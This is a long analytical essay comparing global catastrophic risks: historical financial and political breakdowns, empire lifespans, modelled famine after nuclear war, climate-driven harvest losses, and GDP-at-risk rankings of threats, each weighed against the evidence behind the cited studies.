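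Reeves, McKee and Stuckler (2014) estimated that the recession after 2008 led to at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America. The toll in poor countries was probably higher. Friedman and Schady (2013) estimated 28,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009 alone. These estimates come from statistical models and leave out many countries and causes of death. Together they total about 60,000 deaths at the high end, and a global catastrophe at the 10% threshold would have required more than 10,000 times as many. The Depression might have a far larger toll if it helped cause the Second World War, but those would be deaths from war, with finance as one of the war's causes.

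### What counts as political breakdown

The terms state failure, civil war and regime collapse overlap. State failure means that a central government loses authority over its territory, as Somalia's did in the early 1990s. A civil war is an armed conflict between a state and its domestic opponents. A regime collapses when its system of rule falls, whether or not anyone dies or the next government is better.

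The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, turned these ideas into rules for counting. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents its model. The team counted a conflict as a civil war if it caused at least 1,000 deaths in total and at least 100 a year. It defined an "adverse regime change" as a sudden loss of central authority or a shift to a more radical or less democratic regime, such as a drop of six points within three years on a 21-point scale of democracy. This category includes state failure. The team also counted mass killings of ethnic or political groups, but not peaceful moves to democracy.

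The team found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, about three a year. Half were complex cases, in which several kinds of breakdown overlapped or followed closely on one another. The rate was 1.9% per country per year, which compounds to about 85% over a century, but the risk varied widely between countries. Sub-Saharan Africa had 49 of the episodes.

The threshold for inclusion is low. The list includes France in 1958, when one republic replaced another, and the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982, because of the conflict in Northern Ireland. It also includes Rwanda from 1990, where a genocide killed well over half a million people. A count that weights these cases equally measures how often politics breaks down, but gives almost no information about how bad a breakdown can get.

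The deadliest political breakdowns were much worse than any financial crisis, but they still killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Historians usually put the toll of the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–1864) at 20 to 30 million, or about 2% of the world's population at the time. When the Soviet Union broke up, its economy and political system failed together, and Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994.

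A worldwide collapse would require many states to fail at about the same time. The chance of that depends mainly on how strongly breakdowns are linked, which the average rate does not measure. If three breakdowns start in an average year and each is independent of the others, the chance of 20 in the same year is less than one in ten billion, and nine or more should start in the same year only about once in 260 years. Breakdowns are not independent, however. At least nine began in 1991, and five of those came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

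### A model that found the right countries for a while

Goldstone and colleagues wanted to identify countries at risk two years ahead. They matched 117 of the episodes with three countries each, all in the same region and stable at the time. They then looked for differences in the data from two years before the breakdown, much as medical researchers compare heart patients with similar healthy people.

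They expected to need a complicated model, but four predictors did as well as anything else they tried:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries
- state discrimination against a minority

The type of regime mattered most. The most fragile countries were partial democracies with "factionalism", where rival blocs compete for power and refuse to compromise. Their odds of breakdown were 37 times those of full autocracies. Full democracies and full autocracies did not differ significantly in their odds of breakdown. Recession, inflation and public debt did not improve the forecasts.

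James Vreeland, a political scientist, objected that the coding of factionalism already counts some low-level violence, which would mean the model partly uses violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the model, and factionalism remained just as strong a predictor. This answers the objection fairly well, though the people who code factionalism may still be influenced by other signs that a country is in trouble.

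The model classified more than 80% of both unstable and stable cases correctly. In a stricter test, the team forecast the years 1995 to 2004 using only information available at the time. Of the 21 breakdowns, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. The model also gave 233 false alarms, counting each country once per year. Only 7% of warnings were followed by a breakdown, but the rate without a warning was 0.3%, so the model was still good at sorting countries by risk.

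*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010 and destabilised several autocracies, were only part of the reason. The paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If a model of single countries can go out of date within a decade, using the 1955–2003 rate to forecast the whole century is much riskier.

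### How long states last

Records of ancient and medieval states cover a much longer period. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, analysed 168 empires from the third millennium BCE onwards. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210. Their lifespans fitted an exponential curve, which is what one would expect if the risk of ending were the same every year regardless of age. The chance that an empire lasts at least *t* years is then

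*e*^(−*t*/298)

On this estimate, an empire has about a 28% chance of ending within the next century, whether it is 50 years old or 500. An earlier study of 41 ancient empires found the same pattern, with an average lifespan of about 220 years. Empires that lasted less than three centuries also ended with little warning, since they were usually still close to their greatest size.

A study led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer found that a state's risk of ending depended on its age. The team applied survival analysis, a method for studying the risk of death at different ages, to 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk rose over the first two centuries and then stayed high, according to Resilience, a website about environmental and social change. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the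 team, thinks droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society.

The two findings are closer than they seem. A risk that rises for two centuries and then levels off produces a distribution of lifespans not very different from an exponential one, and 168 empires may be too few to tell the two apart. Ciliberti's test also used an average calculated from the same data, which makes a good fit somewhat more likely.

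Either result is harder to apply today. The United States is 250 years old counting from independence, but about 160 counting from the end of its civil war. The modern world economy has no agreed starting date. Scheffer, quoted by the University of Exeter, thinks modern societies cannot expect to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier states, though he does not claim that modern and premodern societies are the same.

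### What gets onto a list of fallen states

The average lifespan of states depends on how researchers decide when each one begins and ends. Ciliberti's data list the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state that lasted more than a thousand years, but list each Chinese dynasty separately. Combining the dynasties would make China one of the longest-lived states in the data and raise the average, while splitting Rome from Byzantium would lower it.

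States that fell young are the most likely to be missing from lists of historical states, because a kingdom that lasted 15 years may have left no inscriptions or coins. The lists therefore overrepresent states that survived their early years, which makes young states look safer than they were. This could explain at least part of the rise in risk with age that Scheffer's team found, even if the true risk was constant.

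A state can also end without a collapse. A dynasty can fall in a palace coup while farmers go on paying the same taxes to the same officials, and a conquered kingdom may become a well-run province. Neither study estimates what share of endings involved a large loss of population or complexity. If it were only one in ten (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of collapse per century would be about 3% instead of 28%.

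Political breakdown also makes its own effects hard to measure. China's census recorded about 53 million people in 755, just before the An Lushan rebellion, and about 17 million in 764. By then the government had lost control of much of the country and could no longer count the people living there. The missing 36 million, which some writers have taken as a death toll, therefore also include refugees, people hiding from the tax collector and the populations of whole provinces that sent in no returns. The political collapse was severe, but the number of people it killed cannot be worked out from the census.

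### Three explanations of collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, roads and laws, which all take resources to maintain. The benefits of each addition are large at first but shrink over time, until a society needs more resources just to maintain its current standard of living. At that point it has few reserves left for a shock, and some of its members may do better by breaking away.

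Rome is Tainter's best-known case. Early conquests paid for themselves with plunder, but once the easy targets were gone, the empire still had to pay for garrisons and administrators. Emperors met the cost partly by reducing the silver in the coins, which had been almost pure under Augustus and contained only a few per cent silver by the 260s. The theory fits Rome well but is harder to test in general. Nobody has a good way to measure the benefit of adding another layer of officials, so researchers may infer falling returns from the collapse they are trying to explain. Tainter also accepts that a new source of energy or wealth can postpone the problem, so the theory cannot predict when a society will collapse.

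Structural-demographic theory does produce forecasts with dates. Goldstone, who later led the Task Force paper, first developed it to explain early modern revolutions, and the historian and modeller Peter Turchin extended it. Turchin multiplies three pressures: falling living standards for ordinary people, too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and a state that lacks money and public trust. Because he multiplies them, the result is high only when none is low.

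In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, with a possible peak around 2020. He pointed to stagnant wages, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt in the United States. In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in both regions, and early the next year a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

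Turchin deserves credit for publishing the forecast when few people expected unrest. But it included no probability or threshold for success, and he was one of the two people who graded it. If demonstrations and riots had an even chance of increasing in any decade, the result favours the theory by at most two to one. The unrest also fell far short of the 1,000 deaths that the Task Force requires for a civil war, so even a complete success would be evidence more about riots than about collapse.

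Luke Kemp, who led *Climate Endgame* and was also on Scheffer's team, sees inequality as central to collapse. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. Societies built on domination, which Kemp calls "Goliaths", arise where rulers can seize stored wealth such as grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. As elites take more for themselves, corruption and infighting weaken the society until a shock brings it down. Kemp argues that many people were better off afterwards because they no longer had a ruler who taxed and conscripted them.

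In all three accounts, the main weakness lies inside society, and drought or invasion is secondary. The accounts differ on what that weakness is, but the same case often fits more than one of them. Late Rome, for example, had an expensive administration, feuding elites and extreme inequality at the same time.

### Does the past apply to a connected world?

Past collapses were regional. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, but the eastern half lasted until 1453, and people in China or the Americas were unaffected. Collapses were also often partial. When the Maya abandoned many of their southern cities in the ninth century, some northern ones were still growing. Skeletons from several parts of the former western empire suggest that people grew taller after Roman rule ended, which is usually a sign of better nutrition. One could reasonably conclude from this evidence that collapse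 harms rulers but has mixed effects on everyone else.

The evidence on height is limited, however, because only survivors and their descendants could benefit from a collapse. If war or disease killed a third of a region's farmers, the rest would have more land each, and their children might well grow taller. People who starved or died in childhood do not appear in an average of adult heights. Average health could therefore improve even after a collapse that killed many people.

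Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be a relief. Most people in the past grew their own food and could carry on without a state, but few people in a modern city could. Some of the rulers who might fight over a failing state today also have nuclear weapons instead of swords. In 1988, Tainter argued that no single nation could collapse on its own any more, because its neighbours or creditors would take it over or prop it up. He thought any future collapse would be worldwide.

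The economic record supports part of this argument. After 1945 West Germany received food and money from the United States, whose economy had grown strongly during the war. After 2008 Greece borrowed from the rest of the eurozone and the International Monetary Fund, and the US central bank lent dollars to central banks abroad. Reinhart and Rogoff therefore measured recovery times mostly in countries that could trade with, and often borrow from, others in better shape. A crisis that hit every country equally hard would probably last longer, but there is no historical average for how long.

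Trade and lending also make local collapse less likely. A country whose harvest fails can import grain, which few ancient kingdoms could do on any scale. So economic ties may well have made small collapses rarer and a worldwide one more likely, but the record can support only the first of these claims. The connected world economy, if dated from about 1870, has gone some 155 years without collapsing. By the rule of three, this is compatible with an annual risk of up to about 2%, or 86% over a century.

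The closest precedent may be the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE, where several kingdoms depended on one another for copper, tin and grain. Within a few decades the Hittite empire and the palace states of Greece had fallen, and Greece lost writing for about four centuries. Egypt survived but was weakened, and Assyria fared better than most. Historians disagree about how far the links between the kingdoms caused the collapse, since drought, migration and war also played a part, but trade did not prevent it.

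Even the Great Depression left many countries relatively unharmed. Of the 39 countries for which Barro and Ursúa list GDP disasters, 22 had one during the Depression and 17, including the United Kingdom, did not. Even in a connected world, therefore, countries can still get outside help to recover from a crisis if some large economies avoid the worst of it and are willing to help. In the early 1930s, many large economies raised tariffs instead.

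## Simulated harvests after nuclear war and under global warming

A country whose harvest fails can import food only if other countries have some to sell. Nuclear war and climate change could both cut harvests on several continents at once, and researchers can express the damage from either in calories. Food is therefore the best common measure for comparing the two. It works less well for a banking crisis or the fall of a government, which can leave people hungry even when crops grow normally.

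### From burning cities to failed harvests

The severity of a nuclear winter would depend largely on how much soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. The stratosphere begins about 7 km up at the poles and as high as 20 km at the Equator. Sunlight also heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air, and the warm air rises and carries the soot higher. Satellites tracked smoke from the Australian wildfires rising in this way from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020.

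The height that smoke reaches depends partly on the type of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge under a single rising column that draws in wind from all sides, and nearly everything beneath it burns. In a conflagration, a front of flame moves with the wind, and the smoke usually rises less. The firestorm that followed the bombing of Hamburg in 1943 sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 km. The atomic bomb on Nagasaki started a fire only about a quarter as large as Hiroshima's, possibly because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

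More soot means less sunlight, but not in proportion. If smoke has an optical depth of τ, a measure of how strongly it scatters and absorbs light, the share of direct sunlight that gets through is

*e*^(−τ)

Smoke with an optical depth of 1 lets through about 37% of sunlight. Doubling the smoke lowers that to 14%, so the added smoke blocks much less light than the original smoke did. The National Academies estimate that each million tonnes of soot reduces sunlight by about 2.7 watts per square metre, up to about 5 million tonnes. That rate cannot hold at 150 million tonnes, because it would remove some 400 watts per square metre, about twice the sunlight that reaches the ground on average. An error in the amount of soot therefore matters less for a very large war than for a small one.

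Scientists have also lowered their estimates of the cooling. The 1983 study that introduced nuclear winter found temperature falls of up to 35 °C in the middle latitudes, but its model had only one dimension, height. Three-dimensional models later gave falls of around 10 °C, as Baum recounts, and some researchers proposed the name "nuclear autumn". Early claims about famine had an even weaker basis. When the astronomer Carl Sagan described the effect on farming in 1983, his source was a private communication with two people.

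### Five billion people without food

In 2022, Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues modelled how soot from a nuclear war could cause hunger. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, then fed the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins quote the best-known results, which are more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

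| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed by the explosions | Change in world food supply in the second year | People without food at the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
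| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

*The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war in which the targets include the United States, Russia, China and several US allies.*

In the smallest simulated war, harvests of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, more than in any year since world records began in 1961. Food supply still rises, because people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. In the largest war, harvests fall by about 90% after three or four years. Cropland cools by up to 14.8 °C, compared with average global cooling of about 5 °C in the last ice age.

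The death tolls depend on several assumptions about how people react. Xia and colleagues assumed all international trade in food stops and people eat all stored food in the first year. They assumed each country then gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day, enough to survive, and gives the rest nothing. They used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion and did not subtract people killed by the bombs.

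Much of the hunger in the smaller wars comes from the end of trade. Xia and colleagues calculated that even with normal harvests and no war, stopping trade would leave about 5% of the world's people, or about 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where people also eat some of the animal feed.

Their figures also give a rough idea of what perfect sharing would achieve. The average person consumed about 2,310 calories a day in 2010, so the world could lose 17% of its food and still give everyone 1,911. The 27-million-tonne war causes almost exactly that loss, and 1.4 billion people starve in it without trade. After the largest war, perfect sharing would only reduce the number of people without food from 5.3 billion to about 4.8 billion. Famine after a regional war would therefore be largely due to how food was distributed, while the largest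 war would leave too little food for everyone to survive.

The effects also vary greatly by country. In the largest war, food supply falls by 99% in the United States and Russia and by 65% in India. Australia does much better because nearly half its calories come from wheat, which grows there about as well as before in the simulation. Xia and colleagues point out that Australia and New Zealand would probably receive many refugees.

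Some of the model's simplifications make the famine too severe and others make it too mild, and nobody knows which matter more. Farmers in the model do not switch to hardier crops or move to warmer land, and nobody builds greenhouses. But the model also omits shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light, the loss of pollinators and killing frosts, all of which would reduce harvests further.

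### How much of the soot would rise?

The main challenge comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest war in the table, with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons. They simulated the fireballs, the spread of fires and the rise of smoke instead of choosing an amount of soot in advance. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it never rose above about 12 km, and the weather soon removed it. Significant effects on world temperature lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

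Reisner and colleagues also put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper atmosphere of their climate model. The results resembled those of earlier studies, so the disagreement is mainly about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the type of fire.

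Alan Robock, a climate scientist who also worked on the famine estimates, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, stopped its simulations too early, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. The Los Alamos team answered in 2019, in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. They ran new simulations with different amounts of fuel and argued that the wind speed they had used, 2.4 metres per second, was low enough for a firestorm. They accepted that the role of clouds needed more work.

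The National Academies report that heat from condensing water can raise a plume by several kilometres, which could make the soot last for years instead of a week. Rain would remove some of the soot, but a simulation that omits this heat probably underestimates how high the smoke rises.

The Los Alamos figures imply that about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere, whether there was little fuel or a great deal. But more fuel produced much more soot, so the amount in the stratosphere rose from about 0.2 million tonnes to 1.5 million. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the 5 million tonnes that Xia and colleagues used for a war with the same weapons.

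Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, reached a conclusion between the two. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) found that weak fires, whose smoke rose only 2 to 4 km, had a negligible effect on climate. Intense fires had a substantial effect, but the dimming lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

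The choice of climate model explains part of that gap. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the amount in the stratosphere falls to 37% of its starting level in two to three years in the Livermore model, and in about eight years in the model that Los Alamos and its critics both used. After four years, about 20% of the soot would remain if that fall takes two and a half years, and 61% if it takes eight. The number of harvests that fail in a simulation therefore depends on the climate model as well as the fire.

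Wildfires provide rare real-world evidence of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. Using satellite estimates of the smoke from the Australian fires, the National Academies calculated that an average of 28% got that high, plus or minus 27 percentage points. The 6% from Los Alamos is much lower but falls within that margin. Forests also differ from cities, and only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke was black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight most strongly. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed that all the smoke would be black carbon.

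Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have long tended to expect severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because an attack that starved the attacker's own population would be a poor military option. That interest is a reason to want independent checks, but it is not evidence about how high smoke rises. The pattern also fits Livermore badly, since the weapons laboratory's results include substantial effects from intense fires.

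### A smaller war and a longer list of unknowns

The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not choose between the competing studies. They concluded that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well, but know much less about how a war would be fought, how cities would burn and how societies would react. Each step in the estimate adds uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six steps, and each could typically be off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the final answer could typically be off by a factor of about five and a half.

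The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in Xia's largest war. The committee assumed that each side would use about half its arsenal and keep the rest to deter other enemies. It also wanted future studies to include a realistic share of targets outside cities, where there is less to burn. Both changes would reduce the soot, but not necessarily by half, because the densest cities produce the most soot per bomb and might still be targets.

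The estimate of 150 million tonnes of soot from the largest war could be nine times too high and the war would still pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, provided that trade stops. In Xia's table, 16 million tonnes of soot leaves 926 million people without food, more than a tenth of humanity.

The Los Alamos results might imply a larger reduction than that. Their range is 0.2 to 1.5 million tonnes of soot, compared with the usual 5 million, and reducing 150 million tonnes in the same proportion would give between 6 and 46 million. This is a crude calculation, because large and small bombs burn cities differently. The resulting range covers almost everything in the table from the smallest war to the second largest, or from a few hundred million people without food to about 2.5 billion. More recent modelling has begun to cover 10 to 25 million tonnes for a war between major powers,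 a range that most earlier studies skipped.

The National Academies want several teams to run the same scenarios on different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. In 2027, a United Nations panel is due to publish a study of the effects of nuclear war. Until then, it would be a mistake to treat the 5 billion figure as a central estimate, because it is for a very large war with a lot of soot and no trade.

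### Harvests in a warmer world

In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. The world has already warmed by about half that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a best estimate of 2.7 °C for a similar emissions path, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. That leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 3.5 °C, not counting the chance of higher emissions. The IPCC's best estimate for its highest emissions path is 4.4 °C, but most analysts now consider emissions that high unlikely.

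Researchers estimate the effect on crops in two main ways, one of which is to simulate how plants grow. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues combined many such models in 2021 and found that on the highest emissions path, maize yields would fall by 24% late this century while wheat yields would rise by 18%. Wheat benefits from extra carbon dioxide, which helps it grow, and from warmer weather in the north.

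Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025) used records from real farms in more than 12,000 regions, so their estimates include the ways farmers already adapt to heat. They found that each further degree of warming would cut world food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Compared with a future without the warming, yields of six staple crops by 2100 would be 11% lower if the world quickly stopped adding greenhouse gases and 24% lower if emissions kept rising.

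The two methods differ on whether harvests of wheat, which supplies about a fifth of the world's calories, rise or fall. But neither produces a loss close to the 90% simulated for the largest nuclear war. For average harvests, even the worse estimate for warming is closer to the losses in a regional nuclear war.

Averages do not show how bad individual years could be, however. Kemp and colleagues' *Climate Endgame* cites a study of the four largest maize exporters. In any given year, the chance that all four lose more than 10% of their crop is 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. Importing countries would then face both shortages and high prices, and exporters might keep their grain at home, a smaller version of the end of trade that Xia and colleagues assumed. The maize estimate does not account for new crop varieties, though, which plant breeders would have decades to produce.

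### Heat limits and tipping points

Heat can also kill people directly. The body cools itself by sweating, which works less well in humid air. The wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporating water can reach, accounts for both heat and humidity. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody could survive long at a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C, even resting in the shade. They calculated that some regions would begin to pass this limit at about 7 °C of global warming, and that most places where people now live would pass it at 11 to 12 °C.

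Later laboratory tests suggest a lower limit. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues (2022) found that young, healthy adults in humid conditions began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C. Dangerous heat will therefore arrive at less warming than Sherwood and Huber calculated, and it will stop outdoor work well before it kills. This matters for food because many farmers in hot countries work by hand, and crop models usually don't account for farmers. Still, air conditioning and migration can protect people who can afford either.

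Tipping points are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. Some of these changes are slow, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, which would take many centuries. The tipping point most relevant to food this century may be the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north. The *Global Tipping Points Report* (2023) warned that this collapse, combined with global warming, could remove about half of the area suitable for growing wheat and maize.

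That loss would be comparable to the loss from a large regional nuclear war, though calories would not necessarily fall by half along with the land, because farmers could plant other crops. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The remaining chance of a collapse is too large to dismiss, and few crop projections include it.

### Has research neglected the worst cases?

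Kemp and colleagues think scientists have paid too little attention to warming of 3 °C or more. They base this partly on a count of how often IPCC reports mention different temperatures, in which the higher ones appear less often than their probability would justify. They also describe how some simulations suggest that low clouds over the oceans might break up at carbon dioxide levels the world could approach by the end of the century, adding about 8 °C of warming. We can learn little from crop models about harvests in such a world, because nobody has farmed in one.

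Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already has too many extreme scenarios, because so many studies use the highest emissions path. Many studies do calculate the harm to one crop or one region on that path, but few examine whether a society could hold together if all those harms came at once. Kemp and colleagues mainly want research on that question. The lack of such research is a reason to study the worst cases, but it isn't evidence of how likely they are.

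The case that warming alone is unlikely to end civilisation depends largely on how slowly it would reduce yields. A 24% loss over 75 years is about 0.4% a year. World cereal yields have roughly tripled since 1961, a gain of about 1.7% a year. If that growth rate halved and warming reduced it by a further 0.4 percentage points, yields in 2100 would still be over 40% higher than today, while the United Nations expects population to grow by about a quarter at most. Halstead's argument that climate change will not cause collapse relies partly on this kind of growth.

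This is a good argument about average supply at the levels of warming that most scientists expect. It is weaker for poor countries that cannot buy imports in a bad year, and it would fail if better seeds and fertiliser stopped raising yields. We can infer little from it about 8 °C of warming. The more important objection is that hunger caused by warming in some countries could lead to trouble in others, including war.

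### Calories, speed and duration

| Scenario | Loss of staple crops | Onset | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with 5 million tonnes of soot | 7% on average over the first five years | Months | Up to about a decade |
| War with 150 million tonnes of soot | About 90% after three to four years | Months | More than a decade |
| Global warming, from fast cuts in emissions to rising emissions | 11% to 24% by 2100 | Decades | Centuries |

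The figures for war apply only if the war happens and the soot rises, while warming is already under way. The baselines also differ. A 7% loss after a war means 7% less food than people had before it, but a 24% loss from warming is relative to what they would otherwise have had in 2100, and could still leave them with more than they have now. Hultgren and colleagues also allowed for farmers adapting, which Xia and colleagues did not.

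Adding up the lost calories would also be misleading. If the largest war cut harvests by an average of 60% for ten years, the total loss would be six years' worth of food. A 15% loss from warming over a century would total 15 years' worth. Yet the war would kill billions of people and the warming might kill far fewer, because people can adjust to a small shortage that lasts for generations but cannot go without food for a year.

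### Stored food, changed diets and food without sunlight

The world stores enough grain to last about four months. These stores would help a great deal after one bad harvest or several moderately bad ones, but less during a decade of failed ones. They cannot make up for a lasting decline in harvests under global warming, although they can cover the worst years if farmers refill them in better ones.

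Changing what people eat would do more, because most of the world's maize and soybeans feed animals, which return only a fraction of the calories they eat. In the smallest war, US food supply rises by 71% when people eat half of that feed. In the largest war, hardly any feed is available to divert, and eliminating all household food waste would only reduce the number of people without food from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion.

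Preliminary modelling by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research organisation, suggests that ending livestock and biofuel production, cutting waste and rationing stored food could roughly triple the calories available after the largest war, even without trade. If that tripled the 1.4 billion people who could be fed in Xia and colleagues' estimate, about 2.6 billion would be without food instead of 5.3 billion. The modelling assumes that power grids and transport still work, which is doubtful after 4,400 nuclear explosions.

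Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines diets based on these foods for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. With an effective response, the diets could meet most nutritional needs, though people might run short of vitamins D, E and K. The calculation shows that such a diet is possible, but not that anyone could build the factories in time. Producing the food would depend on industry, energy and trade, all of which the war would have damaged.

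*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that wheat and carrots are the combination of frost-resistant crops that could feed all of New Zealand on the least land. But the frost-resistant crops the country now grows would fall 26% short of its needs if trade ended without a nuclear winter, and 71% short in a severe one. Those figures exclude milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, which would help for a while. Although New Zealand is one of the best places to survive, its farmers would still have to plant much more of the right crops before the food ran out.

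All of these measures suit warming better than war, because a government has decades to breed new crops or build factories as the climate warms but would have perhaps a year after a nuclear war. Countries could narrow that difference by storing seeds and testing factories in peacetime.

### Clear mechanisms and uncertain ones

In 2021 SJ Beard and colleagues wrote that nuclear winter had a "clear and credible mechanism" for causing global catastrophe and that climate change did not. Baum thinks this is unfair because it compares an extreme nuclear war with moderate warming. Extreme warming has a clear mechanism too, since heat could exceed what the human body can tolerate. People might survive it with air conditioning, just as they might survive extreme cold with heating and stored food, but either would take careful preparation.

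The moderate cases, a war between India and Pakistan and 3 °C of warming, would both leave enough food for everyone if countries shared it. Either would become a global catastrophe only if something else went wrong, such as export bans, epidemics among hungry people or further wars. Baum calls these chains of events clear but concedes that whether they are "credible" may depend on one's standards.

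By this comparison, climate change has as good a claim as nuclear winter to count as a global catastrophic risk, but Baum leaves open which is larger. The extreme case is easier to reach for nuclear war. States already have enough warheads for a very large war and could fight it within days, although researchers disagree about how much soot would rise. Warming of 7 °C or more would require very high emissions for a long time, or a climate that responds much more strongly than scientists expect. Extreme cases therefore probably make up a larger share of the danger from nuclear war this century than of the danger from climate change.

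Baum also leaves open whether the slow pace of warming makes it less dangerous. People have time to adapt, but they may put it off because no single year seems bad enough to require it. Warming also lasts for centuries, while the sky would clear within a decade or two of a nuclear war, and a society that survived could go back to farming in something like the old climate. A society that collapsed under extreme warming would have to rebuild while the climate was still hot.

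## Ranking by economic loss

A bank run, a civil war, a failed harvest and a nuclear attack can be compared by economic loss, because all of them reduce what an economy produces. Analysts usually measure the loss in GDP, as the difference between what the economy would have produced without the event and what it produces afterwards.

GDP measures a year's production, so a burnt city counts only as the goods and services it no longer supplies. The value of its buildings is left out, and rebuilding them counts as new production. Deaths appear only as lost work and spending. Market prices also understate the importance of necessities such as food. Farming, forestry and fishing make up roughly 4% of world GDP, so subtracting 90% of their output, about the harvest loss in the largest simulated nuclear war, would reduce world GDP by only 3.6%. The United States lost eight times as large a share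 of its GDP in the Depression, yet its death rate fell.

### GDP at risk

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2019 Executive Summary* (2018) ranks 22 threats to 279 cities that produce 41% of world output. The researchers built about 12,000 scenarios, each with a size and a probability. They estimated how much output each city would lose, including losses that reach it through its trading partners. They also gave each city a rate of recovery, which depends on its wealth, insurance, infrastructure and government. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives GDP at risk:

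GDP at risk = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + …

Here *p* is the chance of a scenario in a year and *L* is the output it would cost before the city recovers.

| Threat | Rank among 22 | GDP at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Market crash | 1st | $109 billion |
| War between states | 2nd | $83 billion |
| Tropical storms | 3rd | $66 billion |
| Floods | 5th | $40–66 billion |
| Civil conflict | 7th | Under $40 billion |

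*The last two figures follow from the threats ranked just above and below them.*

The estimated loss from all 22 threats together was $577 billion, or 1.57% of the cities' output. *Cambridge study reveals impact of risk scenarios to global GDP in 2020* (Osental) gives the total for 2020 as $584 billion. The top two threats seem stable. Resilience First (2022), a business network, still listed market crash first and war between states second. Its figure for flooding was about half its figure for war.

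The order depends on how the researchers group the threats. Market crash is the largest single threat, but natural catastrophes as a class come to $174 billion, more than the $149 billion for finance and trade. Neither climate change nor nuclear war has its own entry. Climate change raises the assumed frequency of some natural catastrophes, but that class also includes earthquakes, volcanoes and storms that would happen without it. Any allowance for nuclear war is part of the $83 billion for war.

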